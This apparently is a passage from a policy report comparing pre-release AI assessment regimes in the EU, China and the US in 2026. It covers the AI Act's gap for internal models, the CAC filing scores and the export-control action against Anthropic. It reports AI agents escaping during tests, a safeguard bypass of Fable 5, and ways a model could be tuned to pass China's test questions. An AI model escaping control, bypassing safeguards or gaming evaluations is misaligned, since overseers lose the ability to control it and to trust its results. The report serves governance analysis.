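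The provision covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. It also covers systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. So if a frontier developer built an emotion-recognition system on its own model and could not rely on harmonised standards, the Commission would be responsible for the assessment.

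Few other systems qualify at present. Among systems built on a company's own model, the article excludes AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, as well as systems for critical infrastructure, the courts and several kinds of public authority. Most of the remaining systems need only self-assessment. Biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act currently involves notified bodies, and no system has to comply before December 2027.

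The scope could grow without another amendment. If the Commission moved recruitment systems to third-party assessment under Article 43(6), it would also become responsible for assessing any recruitment system that OpenAI or Google built on its own model. The arrangement might also serve as a pattern for assessing models themselves, with one EU authority in charge, specialist bodies doing the tests and developers paying, but Article 75 currently gives the Commission no power to assess a model before release.

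### Models that stay inside the company

Any check that depends on release misses models that a company uses only internally. A developer might train a model and use it to write code and run experiments for months without ever selling access to it. The model could be stolen or escape during that time.

The AI Act mostly does not cover models that have not been placed on the EU market. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on that market, which means supplying them commercially, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by Springlex, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

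The rules for systems also cover a system that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use. A firm that builds a tool to rank its own job applicants may therefore need a conformity assessment, while a firm that keeps a model capable of serious cyberattacks for its own research probably does not.

Other parts of the Act give some support to the opposite view. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training has finished. Recital 97 exempts models used only for internal processes, under certain conditions, but it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can help interpret an article, but it cannot override one as plain as Article 2(8).

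The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may settle part of this, because the escapes happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase if a provider suffers "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts have questioned that claim.

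Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it doesn't fit the escapes well. The Act uses that term for testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to escape. The Commission's better argument is probably that a company with a model on the market was already required to assess the risks of developing it. An escape during testing could then be evidence that the company assessed those risks poorly. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never released.

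Even if the Commission wins, its theory applies only once a company has lost control of a model and the effects have reached the EU. The theory may justify a fine, but it cannot support a compulsory check beforehand. The code of practice goes further, because signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. However, a company can avoid that promise by not signing.

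Legislators could close much of the gap by starting the duties when training passes a certain size or when a company first uses a model internally. Enforcing this against a company that keeps its model in California would be difficult, because the model has not entered the EU market. The EU could still refuse to admit that company's later models unless the company had let someone assess the ones it kept for itself.

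## China's security assessment before public release

A company in China usually has to assess the safety of a chatbot, image generator or similar service and file the results with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. More than 1,200 services have completed the process since 2023. The assessment focuses on a model's training data and the content of its answers, and includes almost nothing on dangerous capabilities or loss of human control.

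### Who has to file

The legal basis for the assessment is the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect that August. An earlier draft required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities".

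That phrase is vague enough to cover almost any general chatbot, since people can ask it about politics and share its answers. Foreign brands have to file too. In November 2026, Apple Intelligence completed a filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

A company may use a generative model internally without filing. The Measures also do not apply to services not offered to the public in mainland China, such as a chatbot sold only abroad. It is less clear whether a developer must file if it only publishes a model's weights for download, because the Measures regulate services rather than models.

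Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down services that skip the filing, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). That total does not show how many lacked a filing.

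### From the provincial office to the national register

A company submits its assessment report to the internet office of its province, along with material such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and question the model themselves, then pass the filing to the CAC for a second review. If the CAC accepts it, the service receives a filing number and may open to the public.

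An app that only calls a model already on the register doesn't go through this full process. It registers with the local office and must display the model's name and number. The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the earlier ones from Cui (2025) in China Daily, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

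| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these figures do not count separate models or companies. Many filed services are variants of others. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reports that of 201 models filed in the capital, developers had built 92 independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from models already on the register.

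In Beijing, filing took two months on average by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Officials had shortened the process by giving applicants one-on-one guidance. Beijing handles the most filings in the country, so other provinces may well be slower.

### How guidance became the test

The Interim Measures do not specify how safe a service has to be. TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, first did so in detail in February 2024, when it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). As a technical document, it ranked below a national standard, but it directed companies to follow its assessment method when they filed and to submit the report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described it as setting a clear standard for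 the assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect that November. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, so in principle a company may ignore it. In practice, the filing is compulsory, and the standard's introduction names filing as one of its purposes. An applicant that ignored the standard would therefore have to persuade officials that some other method was as good.

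European harmonised standards are similarly voluntary, but meeting them gives a company the presumption of conformity. A Chinese company with good scores has no comparable right to a filing number. China's scheme uses measurable criteria, as a conformity assessment does, but the regulator keeps much of the discretion of a licensing authority.

### What a model must score

The company builds its own question banks. Under the 2024 document, it could then run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it ran the assessment itself, three people had to sign the report: its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part.

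The 2025 standard kept the numbers from the 2024 document:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% | 15 |
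| Training data, checked by hand | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |

The company runs the first test twice, once with human reviewers and once with software such as keyword filters or classifiers, and must score at least 90% each time. It also uses software to check at least a tenth of the training data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If more than 5% of the material from a website or other source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not train on that source.

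Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on the smallest permitted samples. Reviewers find a listed risk in 80 of 1,000 answers, for a score of 92%, and the software finds one in 95 of 1,000, for a score of 90.5%. The chatbot refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96.7%. It passes all three tests, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and that 8% is too high. Because it has to meet every mark, it fails the assessment of its output. The company now has to make the model less cautious without producing more harmful answers.

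The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids all sensitive subjects. The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and its answers have to be acceptable to the authorities.

The pass marks are averages over many kinds of risk, so a model could pass while failing every question on one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could give a bad answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. It might also pass the refusal test. That bank needs only 20 questions on each risk, so about 12 would be in a sample of 300, and the model is allowed to answer 15 that it should refuse.

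Companies could also game the test by tuning the model to the test questions. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, and it does not appear to require a separate set of questions that were not used in that process. The officials' own questions are the main protection against both problems, so that protection depends heavily on how thorough each provincial office is.

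### What the test covers

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from subverting state power to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. Other parts of the standard cover copyright, consent to the use of personal data, complaints and the protection of minors.

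The assessment doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. The 2024 document had one paragraph urging companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. That paragraph set no test or pass mark, and the 2025 standard dropped it. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent might lose marks for promoting terrorism or producing illegal content, but the test samples answers to a list of questions. It doesn't examine how much a determined expert could get out of the model, or what the model would do as an agent with access to other computers.

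### Why the system can handle so many services

The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. China has therefore shown that a government can require a check before release without halting a fast-growing industry.

The assessment's narrow criteria make it much easier to carry out. A company can sample 1,000 answers and count the bad ones using existing methods, and much of that work can be automated. Companies also do most of the testing at their own expense, and developers who build on a filed model have less to prove. A regulator that wanted evidence about biological weapons or loss of control would need experts who are harder to find, and probably more time for each model.

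The assessment also leaves room for official discretion. The 2024 document let a company report that it met only some of the requirements, as long as it explained the gaps and how it would close them. Officials could then ask for changes or accept the plan. This flexibility makes the register hard to interpret, because a filing number does not prove that the model met every requirement.

Police inspections suggest that the filing misses problems in areas it is supposed to cover. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* reports findings that the Ministry of Public Security released on 6 December 2026. Inspectors visited companies with registered models and services and found problems with how more than 60% of them obtained, labelled or used training data. Some companies' practices differed from their written policies. The article does not explain how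 the police chose the companies, so the share may not hold for the whole industry.

The police also found that most operators had focused their security work on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and the use of data. This is roughly what one would expect from a test whose most prominent scores are for answers.

### Censorship and secrecy

The assessment makes political censorship a condition of market access. The first item on the list of risks is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and the second includes harming the national image. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the 2024 document, and in its introduction it distinguishes such items from risks that other countries also recognise, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data. A democratic government could use the sampling method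 but would have to replace much of the list.

Outsiders can learn little about how the system works in practice. The CAC publishes the names of accepted services but not their scores or assessment reports. Even some of the rules are hard to find. China finalised a companion standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a public copy of the final text when it published a translation of the draft.

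The official defence is that firm rules help the industry grow. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a state news agency commentary, argues that keeping AI safe and controllable makes its development healthier and more orderly rather than holding it back. In People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, praises "prudent regulation" for leaving room for trial and error. The growth of the register partly supports them, since the filing requirement has clearly not stopped new services from appearing, but it does not address the complaints about censorship and secrecy.

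### What changed in 2026

Regulators extended the assessment to more kinds of service in 2026. Rules on AI that imitates human personalities, such as companion chatbots, appeared in April and took effect in July. Chambers reports that such a service needs a security assessment once it reaches thresholds such as one million registered users, and that app stores must check compliance before listing it. The register also began to include models that run directly on phones.

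Chinese policy addresses loss of control separately from the security assessment. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in September, describes a policy that the CAC and two other bodies issued in May. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The authorities are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

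On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced a broader programme. According to Ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), the agency's official Wang Ruomeng promised faster AI legislation, along with safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators are to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under supervision, are meant to limit the burden. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* adds that the standards would run from development to operation. Unlike the filing, they could therefore apply to models before public release. But the agency announced no pass marks, and neither account gives a date for the standards.

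The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a group of experts mostly from Chinese institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set the thresholds in advance. Such testing would be much closer to the check that the filing lacks. Contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent took part, but the report does not represent the government's position.

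If the government agreed, it might not need a new law. Article 17 requires an assessment under "relevant state provisions" but does not specify its contents, so regulators could probably add the agent standard, or a later one on dangerous capabilities, to the existing filing. The assessment rules may get a firmer legal basis anyway. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, an article on Mondaq by the Chinese firm AFD China, urges the government to move them into higher-level legislation so that they carry more authority and are easier to enforce.

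## The United States in 2026: voluntary review and an export-control order

In 2026 the United States had no federal requirement that AI models be assessed before release, whereas China requires an assessment before a chatbot opens to the public. On 2 June President Trump signed an order stating that it did not create such a requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both for everyone. Both models were available again by 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed to limit the launch of its next model at the government's request, and critics now say the country has licensing in practice.

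### From drug-style approval to voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported in early May that the three companies had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with reduced safeguards.

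On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were studying a much stricter order, under which companies would release new models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines, so the comparison implied a licence for each new model.

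The idea met resistance from the technology industry and from other parts of the White House, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Tech Policy Press notes that the draft Trump was due to sign on 21 May was already voluntary. It still gave the government 90 days with a model, according to PPC Land. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony about an hour beforehand. Newsday reports that he told journalists he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30.

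### What the order set up

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) treats frontier models mainly as hacking tools. It directs several departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

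Developers who choose to take part can then:

1. Ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A power company, for example, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before attackers had a model as good. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between then and public release.

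The threshold determines which models the government looks at, not whether they pass. The order does not specify what result would be bad enough to delay a release, and it does not let the government impose a delay. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the category.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets.

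Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

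Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under its terms, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

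Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone that night. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it to. That seems likely, since they had already asked for a general pause, and one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

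Most new export controls start with a published rule, but an "is informed" letter takes effect without one. In the letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Existing regulations allow the bureau to impose requirements by individual notice, without proposing a new rule and waiting for comments. The department has fairly often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned specific customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national.

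Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions behind the letter, and neither fits well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence where a product might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter did not specify the military-intelligence use of concern or explain why a user in Canada posed the same risk as one in China. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had first followed the Act's steps for consultation and public notice (Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

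### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer reaches France. As Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the user gains access to a capability without possessing the technology. Export law, by contrast, developed around the transfer of goods, software and technical documents.

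For foreign nationals inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to them as exporting it to their home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt is a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations do not cover. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

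The department's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often accused foreign laboratories of this. If a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers, giving access looks more like transferring technology. But ordinary software poses a similar problem. Skilled engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. A judge inclined to defer to the government on national security might not accept this analogy.

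*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, sets out a narrower theory. An individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the dispute over release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and most questions to a chatbot have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

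In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered them, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

Export controls apply much more clearly to model weights. A letter limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but it could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, including some needed to repair its safeguards. Such a letter could also cover a model that a company never releases, which the EU's AI Act mostly does not. But export controls can do little about a model once its developer has published the weights.

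A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether access is an export.

### The case for acting

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. If this account is right, speed mattered a great deal, because attackers could have used the model for months while officials wrote a rule. The official who spoke to Axios thought the government needed only a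 few weeks to prepare.

Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had seen only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

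Anthropic later published the results of its own tests, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The government has published nothing comparable, so Anthropic has provided the better evidence on how serious the bypass was. But the company had a product to defend, and officials may have known things they could not disclose.

The government's motives are also in doubt. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and after the June letter Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Its treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

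### How the restrictions ended

The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, this followed two weeks of intense daily talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that Lutnick's letter did not explain.

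A letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models 18 days after the department had imposed it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. According to the company, the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered staff and computing power to help with the tests.

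In Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick describes the two weeks as work to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Approving a model is the role of a licensing authority, which the June order had expressly avoided creating.

### The charge of licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the most detailed case that the voluntary system is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it argues that the June letter turned every later request into a threat.

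OpenAI is its main example. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release, and OpenAI released it the next day.

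This was not licensing in the legal sense, because OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law, at least until it received its own letter. But refusing could have hurt the company, which had just seen its closest competitor lose its best product overnight. Altman's complaint is good evidence that the request changed OpenAI's plans, though it doesn't show how much the threat contributed.

Google is a weaker example because it had agreed to early testing in May, before anyone had received a letter. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before a July release.

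Informal pressure also gives the government a legal advantage. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Courts have much less to review when a company agrees to a request.

Many of the critics want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer calls the June order the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the launch, but accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with judicial review. Bills before Congress would write some form of review into law. Without a legal basis for review, companies face an "opaque, almost vibes-based" system, according to Saif Khan, a former Biden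 administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS.

### The unpublished framework

The administration could have answered some of this criticism with the framework that the June order required by 1 August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose its text, tests or start date. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the document. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

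According to leaked details reported by Fortune (2026), models are to stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who uses them and limited access for the developer's own employees. If this is right, the framework partly covers models that a company uses internally before release, which most other schemes do not. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit theirs. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

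In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the White House AI framework. They included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which usually take opposing sides on such issues. The organisations accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

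Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On 30 October, the government responded that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the text since.

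In late September the administration added a second voluntary instrument. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The use of outside auditors brings the accord closer to third-party assessment than anything in the June order, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and apparently write the standards too.

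### Compared with rule-based assessment

A conformity assessment can also keep a product off the market, but it differs from an export-control order in what the maker knows beforehand and what the maker can do about a refusal.

| | Rule-based conformity assessment | Framework under the June order | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known criteria | Published requirements, often with standards | Classified benchmarks, unpublished framework | None published |
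| Stated reasons | The requirement that the product fails | No published duty to give any | Legal provisions, but no specific concern |
| Deadlines | Often none for the assessor | Up to 30 days of government access | None, in force "until further notice" |
| Appeal | Available under laws such as the AI Act | The order creates no enforceable rights | Lawsuit, with limited grounds |

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, including the risk that detailed cyber tests might help attackers. But it could still publish the threshold and the procedure. The EU's rules for evaluating models, for example, are public.

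The lack of stated reasons caused more trouble in June. Anthropic said that when the letter arrived, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. A toy maker whose train fails the small-parts test knows which piece came off and can fix it, but Anthropic had to negotiate over what would count as a repair. On 18 June, the four House members were still asking what criteria the department would use to lift the order. Lutnick eventually found the safeguards "appropriate" without publishing a standard for them.

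The American system compares rather well on deadlines. Thirty days is far less than the year or more that notified bodies typically need for a medical device, and even the export order, which had no end date, lasted only 18 days. But Anthropic could not have counted on the order ending so soon, and a smaller company might not have had daily access to the Commerce Department.

Companies have the least protection when they want to appeal a decision. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a notified body that withdraws a certificate must give its reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. The June order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review, leaving mainly constitutional claims and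 claims that the department exceeded its powers.

The constitutional claims could be strong. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and carry the burden of proof there. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. If they are, the government would have to give developers much of the procedure that Anthropic lacked in June.

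## American laws and proposals for testing before release

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois leave testing before release to the developer. Proposals for compulsory outside testing multiplied after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Some of the most detailed proposals came from AI companies.

### What three states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they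 have most of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. That evidence should also help legislators write later laws.

New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 borrows from both. It is also the only one of the three laws to require an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

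| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Outside test or approval before release | No | No | No |

The Illinois audit checks only whether a developer keeps the promises in its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The law does not give Illinois the power to decide which models are good or bad. The law firm Akerman compares it to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts about themselves and leaves investors to judge.

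Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". An auditor in Illinois could end up checking the document written for the law.

New York passed a similar requirement for a limited audit but later dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had argued that compulsory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". Illinois should soon provide some evidence on the costs.

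California has been working on standards for assessors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported in June that two legislators were combining their bills on the subject. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of four AI bills that OpenAI had backed. The four bills covered independent evaluation, auditor standards, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots.

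*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes much the same case for the laws of 2025 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that the risks were then too vague for anyone to write good tests, and that legislators might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks that changed in 2026, when models became good enough at finding software flaws to threaten banks and infrastructure.

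### Four designs for federal oversight

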